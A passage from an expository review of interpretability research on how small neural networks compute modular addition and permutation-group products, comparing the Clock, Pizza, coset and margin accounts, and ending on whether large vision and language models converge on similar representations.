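Zhong and colleagues found a different method in transformers whose attention weights they had held constant. These networks can't multiply in the attention layer, so they average the two points.

On the 12-hour clock, 9 and 5 sit at 270° and 150°, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 210°. The midpoint of 6 and 8 also lies at 210°, but further out. The midpoint of 1 and 1 is at 30°, on the same line through the centre but on the opposite side. All three pairs add up to 2 on the clock, and every other pair that does so has its midpoint on this line. Each of the twelve possible answers has its own line, and these lines, 15° apart, cut the disc into slices.

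The network then has to recognise a line whichever side of the centre the midpoint is on. If the midpoint lies in direction t, doubling the angle removes the ambiguity, since 2 × 30° and 2 × 210° are the same direction. Absolute values are enough for this, because |cos t| − |sin t| is never more than 0.17 away from cos 2t. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, one passing on x and the other −x. The resulting score for candidate c is approximately

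|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is 0.5 for 9 and 5, and the second is the Clock's score. For 4 and 10, which are opposite each other, the midpoint is the centre, so every candidate scores zero. No two hours are exactly opposite on a 59-hour clock, but nearly opposite pairs still give weak scores. Zhong and colleagues found that their network compensated for this by using several circles. Some had a companion circle of twice the frequency, on which hours that are nearly opposite on the original circle land close together.

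### Telling the two apart

The formulas give two ways to tell the algorithms apart. In the Pizza, only the average of the two points matters, so moving either point by the same amount changes the scores equally. In the Clock, the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is. The Pizza's score for the right answer also depends on the distance between a and b, while the Clock's doesn't. Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence with distance irrelevance, which is 0 if the distance fully determines the score and 1 if it has no effect.

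| | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the effects of moving a and moving b | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles left in the embedding | 91.4% | 100% |

They also kept only one circle at a time in the constant-attention network and compared the network's scores with each formula. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula about 75%.

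To test what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues blended constant and ordinary attention in different proportions. One-layer transformers with mostly constant attention learned the Pizza algorithm, and those with mostly ordinary attention learned the Clock algorithm, with a fairly sharp transition between them. In wider networks, the transition occurred at a higher share of ordinary attention. They explain that extra width makes the other layers more capable but helps attention less, since each attention weight is still a single number.

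As with the brackets, a measure that ignores the architecture can't predict this change. An architecture-dependent measure could do better, because attention makes multiplication easy to compute and ReLU makes absolute values easy to compute. But Zhong and colleagues didn't calculate such a score, so their explanation is still post hoc.

The comparison also covers only some of the networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy had clearly circular embeddings, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues interpreted the lines and looping curves in the others as signs of further algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler explanation for many of these shapes. A plot that takes its horizontal axis from one circle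 and its vertical axis from a circle of another frequency shows a looping curve, even though both circles are intact.

### Does any network really use the Clock?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". Their argument starts from the first layer after attention, where the input to most neurons is close to

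cos(2πfa/n + φ) + cos(2πfb/n + ψ).

Here n is the number of hours, and the phases φ and ψ determine which values of a and b activate the neuron most. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues call this a simple neuron. They prove that if φ = ψ in every neuron of a given frequency, the neurons' joint activity contains exactly the sum of the two points on the circle. This sum is twice the Pizza's midpoint, and its values fill a disc. If the phases are independent, the activity represents the positions of a and b separately, in four dimensions, and forms a torus (the surface of a ring). The Clock needs a circle on which position depends only on a + b, which simple neurons can't produce.

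They then tested hundreds of networks, including the one Zhong and colleagues had presented as a Clock. In that network, at the frequency they examined, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the neurons, and the points filled a disc, as in a Pizza. The torus appeared only in networks without attention that received the two embeddings side by side.

This makes a strong case against the original description of the first layer, but the two kinds of transformer are not identical. In networks with ordinary attention, some neurons also carry a small term that depends on a + b, so attention performs a little multiplication. How much the two kinds differ depends on the measure. They are five to six times closer to each other than to the torus networks when compared by which inputs activate each neuron most. When they are compared by the effects of changing a and changing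 b, the distance between them is more than half their distance from the torus networks. All these differences are statistically significant, but with thousands of sampled neurons even a trivial difference would be.

In the earlier measurements, the scores of the supposed Clock barely depended on the distance between a and b, which also still needs explaining. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that the strength of this dependence is determined by how well a network's frequencies complement each other and how far its neurons' phases can move apart. On this account, a network could start with discs and still produce Clock-like scores.

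### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken and colleagues go further and count the disc, the torus and the Clock as versions of one algorithm. They compare this algorithm to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets you recover a number from its remainders.

The answer to 9 + 5 on the 12-hour clock leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so it must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. It also leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so it must be 2, 6 or 10. Only 2 is on both lists, so the answer is 2. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers spaced evenly around the clock.

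Circles can do the same thing. With a step of 120°, the hours 2, 5, 8 and 11 fall on the same point, and with a step of 90°, the hours 2, 6 and 10 share a point. If a network adds the cosine scores from both circles, the right answer, hour 2, gets a score of 2, while the best wrong answers, hours 5 and 11, get 1. The right answer therefore leads by 1, compared with only 0.13 on a single circle with a step of 30°.

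Since 59 is prime, it has no exact cosets of this kind. But on the circle of frequency 15, four hours cover 60/59 of a turn, so hours that differ by 4 are neighbours, about 6° apart. A neuron that responds most strongly to hour x also responds strongly to x ± 4 and x ± 8. McCracken and colleagues call such a run of neighbours an approximate coset. Their algorithm uses each of several frequencies to favour an approximate coset that contains the answer, then adds up the scores. The right answer gets the highest total because it is the only one favoured at every frequency.

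They tested this on networks with one to four layers, with and without attention, using ten seeds for each combination of learning rate and weight decay. When they replaced the neurons with fitted waves, accuracy stayed at 100% over a wide range of settings. Simple waves in a and b were enough for the first layer and for networks without attention, but later layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b.

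The evidence on whether networks tend to learn true remainders is mixed. Networks trained on addition modulo 66 used frequencies that give exact cosets more often than other frequencies. McCracken and colleagues trained 100,000 networks on addition modulo 91 (7 × 13) and did not find this pattern. Each of the 45 frequencies appeared about 10,000 times, an average of 4.5 frequencies per network. But the networks tended not to combine related frequencies such as 7 and 14, which would favour some of the same wrong answers.

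### How many frequencies are enough?

McCracken and colleagues model a network as a sum of cosine scores with m frequencies chosen at random, so the right answer scores m. Their Theorem 4.7 gives a number of frequencies that is enough for the right answer to lead every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ:

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 59, a success probability of 0.9 and a lead of 0.5m, the numerator is 8.16 + 3.22 = 11.37 and the denominator is 0.838. The quotient is 13.6, so 14 frequencies are enough. Less demanding requirements need fewer frequencies.

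| Success probability | Lead of 0.156m | Lead of 0.5m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.1 | 9.7 |
| 0.9 | 5.7 | 13.6 |

Trained networks with embeddings typically use three to seven frequencies. That fits the left-hand column and not the right, but McCracken and colleagues chose the value 0.156 because, with a success probability of one half, it simplifies the formula to m > ln n. They say it isn't clear which values best describe a real network. The theorem therefore doesn't predict how many frequencies a network will use. It also gives only a sufficient number, so it doesn't show that fewer would fail. The proof is also heuristic, because it treats cosines as parabolas and uses a rough approximation for factorials. Without the factorial approximation, the requirement in the top left cell falls from five frequencies to three.

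The formula is more useful for predicting how the number of frequencies grows with the size of the clock. Under the strictest requirements in the table, it predicts that a clock with ten times as many hours needs only five or six more frequencies. McCracken and colleagues trained networks on clocks with up to about 5,000 hours and found that the number of frequencies did grow roughly as the logarithm of the number of hours, n, for both prime and composite n.

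### Why one frequency is rarely enough

A solution with a single frequency has the fewest parts and is still correct on every question, because cos(w(a + b − c)) is highest at the right answer whatever the frequency. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) shows that a ReLU network with one hidden layer can implement such solutions. Its neurons can have any non-zero frequencies, including a single shared one, and random phases, as long as each outgoing phase is the sum of the two incoming ones. The chance that the network answers correctly then approaches 1 as the layer gets wider.

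McCracken and colleagues report that networks rarely learn a single frequency, and do so only at the edge of the range of training settings they searched. A rough prediction based on program length is that single frequencies should be about as common as sets of five. Choosing one frequency out of 29 takes 4.9 bits, and choosing a set of five takes 16.9. If each extra bit halves a solution's chance, a particular single frequency should be about 4,100 times as likely as a particular set of five, but there are about 4,100 times as many sets of five.

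The reason they give is that with one frequency on the 59-hour clock, the right answer scores only 0.0057 more than its neighbours. Suppose a network can give its cosine scores a total strength of 100. If it puts all 100 into one frequency, the right answer gets a probability of only 42%. If it divides the strength equally among all 29 frequencies, every wrong answer scores about 102 less than the right one, which is then practically certain. Accuracy is perfect in both cases, but the loss is far lower in the second.

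The local learning coefficient, λ, would be a fairer measure to test than program length because it takes the architecture into account. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* gives a way to build the one-frequency solution directly, so one could estimate its coefficient and compare it with those of trained networks. Even if its coefficient were lower, the free energy formula might not favor it. In the example above, the one-frequency network loses 0.86 nats per question, or about 2,980 over all 3,481 questions. Each unit of λ adds ln 3,481 ≈ 8.2 nats to the free energy, so the network's coefficient would have to be lower by about 366 to offset this loss. Larger weights would shrink the loss, but the explanation would then depend on the size of the weights.

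### Margin maximisation

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, turn this reasoning into a theorem. The margin is the smallest gap, across all questions, between the network's score for the right answer and its highest score for a wrong one. Since doubling all the weights increases the margin without improving the method, they compare networks with the same weight norm. An earlier theorem justifies this comparison. As the penalty on the weights becomes very small, the best possible solution approaches the largest margin available for a given norm.

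They study networks with one hidden layer and no embedding, whose neurons square their input. A neuron with weights u and v for the two inputs computes (u_a + v_b)², which contains the product 2u_a v_b, so it can multiply without attention. For a prime number of hours p, and with at least 4(p − 1) neurons, every network with the largest margin has two properties:

- Each neuron uses a single frequency, and its outgoing phase is the sum of its two incoming phases.
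- Every one of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies appears in at least one neuron.

The proof shows why each neuron specialises in one frequency. A neuron's average contribution to the lead is a sum over frequencies, and each term multiplies the strengths of that frequency in the neuron's three sets of weights. If the neuron splits its weights evenly between two frequencies, each strength falls by a factor of √2 and each product by a factor of 2√2, so the two products together come to 71% of what one frequency would give. The network as a whole needs all the frequencies because the wrong answers all trail by the same amount only when every frequency is present.

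For a 59-hour clock, the theorem requires 232 neurons and predicts 29 frequencies. Morwani and colleagues trained networks on a 71-hour clock and found that the networks came close to the predicted margin and that nearly all their neurons had a single frequency. They also constructed a solution that fits all the data without single-frequency neurons, and showed that it has a smaller margin. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the result to sums of k numbers, although the required width quadruples with each extra number.

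The maximum-margin account predicts the shape of each neuron's weights and correctly implies that single-frequency solutions will be rare. The program-length account has had no success nearly as specific on this task. The maximum-margin account is still consistent with one kind of simplicity, because maximizing the margin for a given norm is equivalent to minimizing the norm for a given margin. Varma and colleagues' circuit efficiency uses the same trade-off between margin and norm. But for a given margin, a network with 29 frequencies has a smaller norm than one with a single frequency, whereas counting parts would make the single-frequency network simpler.

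The theorem does not describe the networks in the Clock and Pizza debate. McCracken and colleagues found close to n/2 frequencies in networks with one hidden layer and no embedding, as Morwani and colleagues predict. When they added a trainable embedding or more layers, the number dropped to a few, and they say they don't know why.

A rough calculation suggests one reason. Suppose a frequency contributes to the scores with strength A. In a one-layer ReLU network without an embedding, A is the product of an incoming and an outgoing weight, and the smallest possible sum of their squares is 2A. Two frequencies of strength A/2 give the same total as one of strength A, so weight decay doesn't penalise using all 29. With an embedding, A is the product of three weights, and the smallest sum of squares is 3A^(2/3). Splitting the strength equally between two frequencies raises that sum by 26%. Weight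 decay then favours fewer frequencies while maximising the margin favours more, so the network could end up with an intermediate number. Morwani and colleagues avoid this conflict by penalising the sum of the cubes of the neurons' sizes, because splitting the strength doesn't increase this penalty for neurons that square their input. The calculation is only a sketch because it treats each frequency as one chain of weights, but changing the penalty could test it.

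*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes a similar gap between theory and trained networks. Neural collapse is a pattern in which a classifier spaces its classes as evenly as possible, which takes p − 1 dimensions for p classes. The paper contrasts this with the two-dimensional circles that networks learn for modular addition. The maximum-margin solution agrees with neural collapse here, because its 29 frequencies take two dimensions each, for a total of 58, or p − 1. Networks with few frequencies depart from both theories.

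Neither theory describes how training reaches its solution. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes how a two-layer network whose neurons square their inputs learns frequencies in steps, but says that a precise explanation of why such waves emerge is still missing. *Beyond Neural Collapse* notes that the last layer usually becomes organised before the embedding settles. A full account would have to predict which frequencies a run keeps, which may depend more on the starting weights than on any complexity score. When the modulus is prime, relabelling the numbers can turn any nonzero frequency into any other, so a measure that ignores the labels must rank them all equally.

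### One algorithm at which level?

Whether separate runs agree depends on what one compares.

| What is compared | Do the networks agree? |
|---|---|
| Answers to all questions | Yes |
| Adding up scores from several approximate cosets | Yes, across the architectures that McCracken and colleagues tested |
| Shape of the first layer's activity | Disc in both kinds of transformer, torus when the embeddings enter side by side |
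| Dependence of the scores on a − b | Varies with attention and width |
| Frequencies | Vary from run to run |

McCracken and colleagues use an example from programming to defend the level at which they compare networks. Breadth-first search, a standard way to explore a set of connected points, is the same algorithm whether the programmer stores the points in a linked list or a queue. They argue that earlier studies disagreed because those studies compared circuits for individual frequencies, while the common algorithm appears only in the whole network.

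That is reasonable, but McCracken and colleagues' description is so broad that it guarantees some of the agreement. An approximate coset can be a run of neighbours of almost any length. The proof that simple neurons respond to approximate cosets is short, which they attribute to having chosen a powerful definition. Once a neuron's input is a wave, it follows that the neuron responds to an approximate coset. Describing a neuron's responses as a combination of waves also rules out little unless the number of waves is limited, because any pattern of responses to 59 hours is a constant plus at most 29 waves.

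One wave per neuron is nearly enough to describe the ReLU networks that Morwani and colleagues trained on addition modulo 71. The neurons had around 90% of their variation in their strongest frequencies, compared with about 12% for a neuron with random weights. A look-up table wouldn't produce this, and neither would a network that adds the numbers and subtracts 71 when needed. So the one-wave description excludes some algorithms that compute the right function.

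Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues propose a looser kind of universality, in which networks learn either one universal shape or a linear projection of it. The disc qualifies because it is a projection of the torus. But the circle that records only a and discards b is also a projection of the torus, and no network could work out the sum from it. To exclude this circle, the definition needs a further condition, such as that the sum can be recovered from the projection.

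The coarse description also leaves out behavior that a researcher might want to predict. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the embedding of their constant-attention network, its accuracy fell to zero for certain distances between a and b. With ordinary attention, accuracy didn't depend on the distance. Both networks add up scores from approximate cosets, so a researcher who knew only that couldn't predict which inputs each network would get wrong once the other circles were removed.

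## Do networks trained on other groups prefer the simplest solution?

Clock addition is one example of a group, a set of operations where doing any two in a row has the same effect as doing one operation in the set, and every operation has one that undoes it. The frequencies on a 59-hour clock are all equally simple once the labels are ignored. But other groups have building blocks of different sizes, so we can rank the blocks by simplicity before training a network.

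### Reorderings as matrices

A row of five cards can be reordered in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways. The task is to take two reorderings, a and b, and name the single reordering, written ab, that has the same effect as b followed by a. This makes 120² = 14,400 questions. The network receives each reordering as one of 120 labels, with no information about cards.

A representation assigns a matrix to each reordering, so that multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for ab. One representation uses 5 × 5 matrices that shuffle a list of five numbers. Shuffling never changes the sum of the numbers, so we can use 4 × 4 matrices if we consider only lists that sum to zero. These matrices form the standard representation. The sign representation assigns each reordering a single number, 1 if it takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. Multiplying the standard matrices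 by the sign gives another four-dimensional representation, the sign-standard.

Four other representations also can't be broken into smaller pieces: two five-dimensional ones, one six-dimensional one and a trivial one that assigns 1 to everything. The squares of the dimensions of all seven representations add up to 120, the size of the group, which confirms that the list is complete. For a clock, the corresponding matrices are 2 × 2 rotations, one set for each frequency.

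The sign narrows the answer only to half of the 120 reorderings. The smallest representations that give every reordering its own matrix are the two four-dimensional ones. Chughtai and colleagues therefore expected networks to learn one of these two arbitrarily, and nothing larger.

### The matrix-multiplication account

They proposed that networks solve the task in three steps. Write ρ(a) for the matrix of a.

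1. Look up ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Score each candidate answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the reordering that undoes c. The trace is largest when the product is the identity matrix, which happens when c is the right answer.

With the clock's rotation matrices, the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), which is twice the Clock algorithm's score.

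Chughtai and colleagues examined one five-card network with 128 hidden neurons in detail. Its embeddings could have used 120 independent directions but used only 17, 16 for the entries of the standard matrices and one for the sign. The trace formula for these two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the output scores. When they deleted the part of the hidden layer that carried the standard matrix of ab, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

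The evidence for step 2 is weaker. Only 11% of the variation in the neurons for the standard representation matched ρ(ab), while 77% matched ρ(a) or ρ(b) alone. The researchers worked out how ReLU neurons do the multiplication only for the sign representation, where every number is 1 or −1.

### Which representations the networks learned

The wider study covered seven groups: clocks with 113 and 118 hours, the rotations and reflections of polygons with 59 and 61 sides, the reorderings of five and of six cards, and the even reorderings of five cards. For each group, Chughtai and colleagues trained four networks with one hidden layer and four one-layer transformers. They also trained 50 one-hidden-layer networks on the five-card task.

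The networks in those 50 runs most often learned two representations, typically the sign and the standard, and consistently learned the sign first. The sign-standard and the two five-dimensional representations appeared less often, at similar rates, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. This is a rough trend towards smaller representations, but networks also learned five-dimensional ones they didn't need, and they learned the standard more often than the sign-standard although both have four dimensions. Some networks with small hidden layers replaced the sign with a larger representation late in training.

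The even reorderings of five cards are a harder test for the ranking by dimension, because their smallest representations that distinguish every reordering have three dimensions. Five of the eight networks still learned a four- or five-dimensional representation first, and one transformer learned only the four-dimensional one.

The number of representations also varied. On the 113-hour clock, the one-hidden-layer networks learned between 10 and 15 frequencies, while the transformers learned three or four, despite having more parameters. Only one frequency appeared in more than one of the four transformers. Chughtai and colleagues rejected strong universality because of this variation between runs. They accepted weak universality because, on their reading, every network used the same three steps.

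They also doubted that dimension was the right measure, because the sign-standard representation performs better than the standard one at the same weight norm. The trace formula explains this. In the standard representation, the trace is the number of cards that the candidate puts in the right place, minus one, so the right answer scores 4 and a candidate with two cards swapped scores 2. In the sign-standard, the right answer still scores 4, but the swapped candidate scores −2 and the best wrong answers score 1. The right answer therefore leads by 3 instead of 2.

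But networks rarely use the standard representation alone. If we add the sign's score at half strength, the standard's lead rises to 3, matching the sign-standard's lead, which doesn't change. The sign-standard may therefore have little advantage in networks that have already learned the sign. If so, a feature's complexity depends on which others the network has already learned, which a fixed ranking of features can't capture.

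### The coset account

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues trained 128 networks on reorderings of five cards and 100 on reorderings of six, using the same architecture. They concluded that the networks learn a different algorithm, in which neurons test whether the answer belongs to a particular coset, such as the 24 reorderings of five cards that move card 1 to position 5.

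Reordering b moves card 1 to an intermediate position, and a then moves it to its final position. Card 1 ends in position 5 only if b puts it in the position from which a fills position 5. A neuron can check this by giving the five intermediate positions the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. It subtracts the value of the position where b puts card 1 from the value of the position from which a fills position 5. If the result is zero, card 1 ends in position 5. If it is positive, the neuron fires, and the output layer lowers the score of every candidate that puts card 1 in position 5. If it is negative, ReLU turns it into zero, and Stander and colleagues say that other neurons have to make up for the lost information. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of card and final position, are enough to identify any reordering.

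More than 99% of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup (a smaller group inside the full one) than overall. Removing the neurons that didn't fit this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-card networks. Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for the sign representation, whose matrices have only one entry.

Whether two runs count as learning the same circuit depends on the account. Stander and colleagues observed neurons that used the cosets of one ten-member subgroup but carried different representations in different runs. Those runs had learned the same circuit by their account but different circuits by the matrix account.

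### Evidence that fits both accounts

The trace of the standard representation is the number of cards that a candidate puts in the right place, minus 1. A candidate puts card 1 in the right place exactly when it belongs to the same "card 1 goes to position j" coset as the right answer. Counting shared cosets therefore gives the same score, up to that constant, as multiplying the matrices and taking the trace. Stander and colleagues prove a more general link of this kind. The close match between the trace formula and the networks' outputs is no reason to prefer the matrix account over the coset account.

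Stander and colleagues relied on interventions to confirm their explanation. They swapped the two embeddings, reversed their signs and replaced ReLU with the absolute value, and each change had the predicted effect. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated these interventions on networks trained on a 53-hour clock. These networks have no exact cosets to use because 53, like 59, is prime.

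| Intervention | Accuracy with five cards | Accuracy on a 53-hour clock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the embeddings of a and b | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

Replacing ReLU with the absolute value also lowered the loss in both cases. Stander and colleagues had presented this as a strange property that only their account predicted, but Wu and colleagues give a more ordinary explanation. ReLU(x) equals half of x plus half of |x|, and the plain x terms cancel across the circuit. The switch therefore roughly doubles the useful signal, which makes a network that is already correct more confident.

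This control is the most useful part of the dispute. An intervention is evidence that a network uses an algorithm only if networks that use a different algorithm would respond differently, and the control networks responded the same way. The control doesn't rule out the approximate cosets that McCracken and colleagues described for modular addition, but the five-card account requires exact ones.

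### How the neurons fit together

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks with one hidden layer on the five-card task. They found that in every network, each neuron carries a single representation and is nearly constant on cosets, matching the two earlier observations. These observations don't explain how the neurons combine to give the right answer.

The missing structure is a set of points that the matrices rearrange. For the standard representation, these are five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and each matrix rearranges them just as its reordering rearranges the cards. (With four cards, the points are the corners of a tetrahedron.) All the neurons in a circuit measure where these points fall along the same line, which gives each position a value that the coset account did not specify.

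For each candidate c, the circuit then adds up one penalty per card. Suppose b moves the card to position p, and the card must be at position q for a to move it to its final position under c. The penalty is the value of q minus the value of p, or zero if that is negative.

Three cards are enough to show this. Positions 1, 2 and 3 have the values 1, 0 and −1. b moves card 1 to position 2, card 2 to position 3 and card 3 to position 1, and a swaps the cards in positions 1 and 2. The right answer leaves card 1 in place and swaps the other two. The table shows the scoring for the wrong candidate that leaves every card in place.

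| Card | Position after b (p) | Position needed (q) | Value of q minus value of p | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0 |

For the right answer, p equals q for every card, so the total penalty is zero. If the values are all different, every wrong candidate gets a positive total. This is because the p and q columns each contain every position once, so the differences between p and q add up to zero, and if some aren't zero, at least one must be positive. The circuit therefore works with 25 neurons, one for each card and final position, without extra neurons to recover the negative differences that ReLU discards.

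### Testing an account by proof

To test their account, Wu and colleagues converted it into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a given network:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the claimed algorithm exactly.
2. Calculate how far the right answer leads in the idealised network. The algorithm's symmetry makes this lead the same for all 14,400 questions, so checking one question is enough.
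3. Calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the questions for which the lead is larger than that limit. The real network must answer all of these correctly.

A wrong account can't inflate the guarantee, because step 3 compares the idealised network with the real one. Testing every question directly also gives the exact accuracy, but it took 2.2 seconds per network, against 0.75 for the proof. The saving is trivial in itself. It matters because the shortcut in step 2 only works if the account has captured a real regularity in the network. (The times leave out the search for each network's points and values.)

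The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks. For most of the others it guaranteed nothing, and inspection showed that many of them didn't fit the explanation. In some, the neurons didn't share one line. These networks had a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had stopped at a poor solution. In others, some of the required combinations of points were missing. A similar program based on cosets alone guaranteed no accuracy above 0% for any network.

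That zero doesn't refute the coset account. The account doesn't specify the positions' values, so the program has to assume the worst-case values, and Wu and colleagues concede that some of their assumptions may have been too pessimistic. They regard the two kinds of test as complementary, because a failed intervention is strong evidence against an account and a tight guarantee is strong evidence for one. By that standard, they have identified the algorithm in about half of their five-card networks. Weak universality depends on the claim that all networks use one algorithm, and that claim is therefore less secure than the original study suggested.

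### A different algorithm gives a different ranking

The new account also changes which representations count as simple. A complete circuit needs one neuron for every ordered pair of points that the matrices shuffle, so its size depends on the number of points. The sign is an exception and needs only two neurons. The sign-standard needs ten points rather than the standard's five, because odd reorderings flip each point to the opposite side.

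| Representation | Dimension | Fewest points | Neurons in a complete circuit | How often the 50 runs learned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 2 | 2 | Most often |
| Standard | 4 | 5 | 25 | Most often |
| One five-dimensional | 5 | 6 | 36 | Less often |
| Sign-standard | 4 | 10 | 100 | Less often |
| Other five-dimensional | 5 | 10 | 100 | Less often |
| Six-dimensional | 6 | 20 | 400 | Never |

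(For the second five-dimensional representation, Wu and colleagues list 12 points in one place, but the subgroup they name there has 12 members and so 120/12 = 10 cosets.)

This explains why networks prefer the standard to the sign-standard, which dimension could not explain. Wu and colleagues say that the number of points correctly ranks all the representations by how often networks learn them. But they proposed this measure after Chughtai and colleagues had published the frequencies, and it doesn't explain why a circuit of 36 neurons appears about as rarely as two circuits of 100.

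The even reorderings of five cards test the measure on data it wasn't designed to fit. The four-dimensional representation needs five points, the five-dimensional one needs six, and each three-dimensional one needs the 12 corners of an icosahedron, so the three-dimensional representations should be the rarest. Yet seven of the eight networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained on this group learned at least one of them, while five learned the four-dimensional representation and three learned the five-dimensional one. Dimension correctly predicts the order of these frequencies, unlike the number of points, but eight networks are too few to settle the matter.

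Four of those seven networks had only 128 hidden neurons, and a complete three-dimensional circuit requires 144, so they must have used something smaller. Wu and colleagues found that 78% of their own networks for this group departed from the complete circuit, and they suspect that networks with missing pairs approximate the full sum in some other way. Until someone works out how those networks compute their answers, the size of the complete circuit is a poor measure of the resources their solution requires.

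## Do unrelated large models develop the same internal features?

For a small mathematical group, mathematicians can list every building block a network might use, and researchers can check which ones it learned. Nobody has such a list for a model that recognises photographs or writes text, so researchers usually compare large models by their internal activity on the same inputs, without first working out what each model computes.

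Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used evidence of this kind to argue that large models are converging. Their hypothesis is that networks trained with different objectives on different kinds of data, such as images or text, are all approaching one statistical model of the world. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the analogy, the training data are the shadows. (A representation here is the list of numbers that a layer produces for an input, and has nothing to do with the matrices of group theory.)

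### Two similarity scores

Two models rarely have the same number of neurons, and their neurons have no shared order. The two usual similarity scores avoid this problem by comparing how each model arranges the same inputs.

The first score measures how many nearest neighbours the two models share. For each input, we find the k other inputs that produce the most similar activity in each model. The score is the fraction of these k neighbours that the two models have in common, averaged over all inputs.

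Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses all the inputs at once. For each model, we subtract the average activity, then make a table with one entry for every pair of inputs. The entry is the product of their activities, multiplied number by number and added up. Then

CKA = Σ (entry in table A × matching entry in table B) / (size of table A × size of table B),

where the size of a table is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 if the tables are the same up to scale. If a model gives each input only a single number, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation.

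Suppose three models each place six words on a line.

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Bus | Apple | Pear | Nearest neighbours shared with A | CKA with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 | | |
| Model B | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 6 of 6 | 0.25 |
| Model C | 0 | 6 | 9 | 15 | 18 | 24 | 2 of 6 | 0.90 |

Model B keeps every pair together but swaps the animals with the vehicles, so its neighbours match but its CKA is low. Model C keeps the overall order but places the dog closer to the car than to the cat. The shared-neighbour score therefore measures local similarity, while CKA measures global similarity.

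Neither score changes if we rotate a model's activity, which mixes all its neurons together. Two models can therefore get a perfect score without any matching neurons.

### The evidence for convergence

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models by their shared nearest neighbours on photographs of places. Models that did well on a standard set of vision tasks resembled one another, while weaker models varied more.

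They then compared vision models with language models on Wikipedia images and their captions. A vision model received the images, a language model received the captions, and the score measured whether the two models gave an image and its caption the same neighbours. Better language models matched the vision models more closely. More detailed captions also raised the score, as one would expect if the two models agree only on information that both receive.

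The highest score between language and vision was only 0.16. With k = 10 and 1,024 image-caption pairs, the models shared an average of 1.6 of ten neighbours. Chance would give a score of 10/1,023, or about a tenth of a neighbour. The agreement is therefore about 16 times the chance level, but on average more than eight of the ten neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or a real difference between the models.

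### Three proposed causes

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence:

- **More tasks.** Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so models trained on more tasks have fewer to choose from.
- **More capacity.** If there is a best representation, larger models are more likely to be able to express it.
- **Simplicity bias.** Large models could fit the same data in many complicated ways, but training favours the simple ones. Huh and colleagues assume that this bias gets stronger as models grow.

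All three predict that larger and more capable models will be more alike, so we can't tell from a trend with size which one is responsible.

Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument for convergence does not depend on simplicity. Suppose a learner is trained to predict which observations occur close together in time. An ideal learner gives each pair a similarity equal, apart from a constant, to the logarithm of how much more often the two occur together than chance would predict. If images and sentences are both complete, one-to-one records of the same events, these logarithms are the same for both, so an ideal learner trained on either must have the same similarities, however simple or complicated its weights are. Real captions leave out most of what is in a photograph, and Huh and colleagues accept that the argument holds strictly only for complete records.

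Good performance may also not be enough to make representations align. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) solves a model built from linear layers that can produce perfectly aligned representations. Most of the weight settings that reach the model's lowest loss are not aligned, so alignment has to come from how training selects among them.

### Correcting the scores for chance

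CKA can be high for models that have nothing in common. Suppose two models give each of 1,024 inputs a list of random numbers. If the lists have 1,024 numbers each, CKA is about 0.5, and with 4,096 numbers it is about 0.8. CKA compares the models' tables of similarities between inputs. In so many dimensions, random lists are nearly perpendicular, so both tables look alike, with large entries on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. Real activity is concentrated in far fewer directions, which lowers the chance level, but wider models can still score higher just because they are wider. The chance level for shared neighbours stays at about 0.01 whatever the width.

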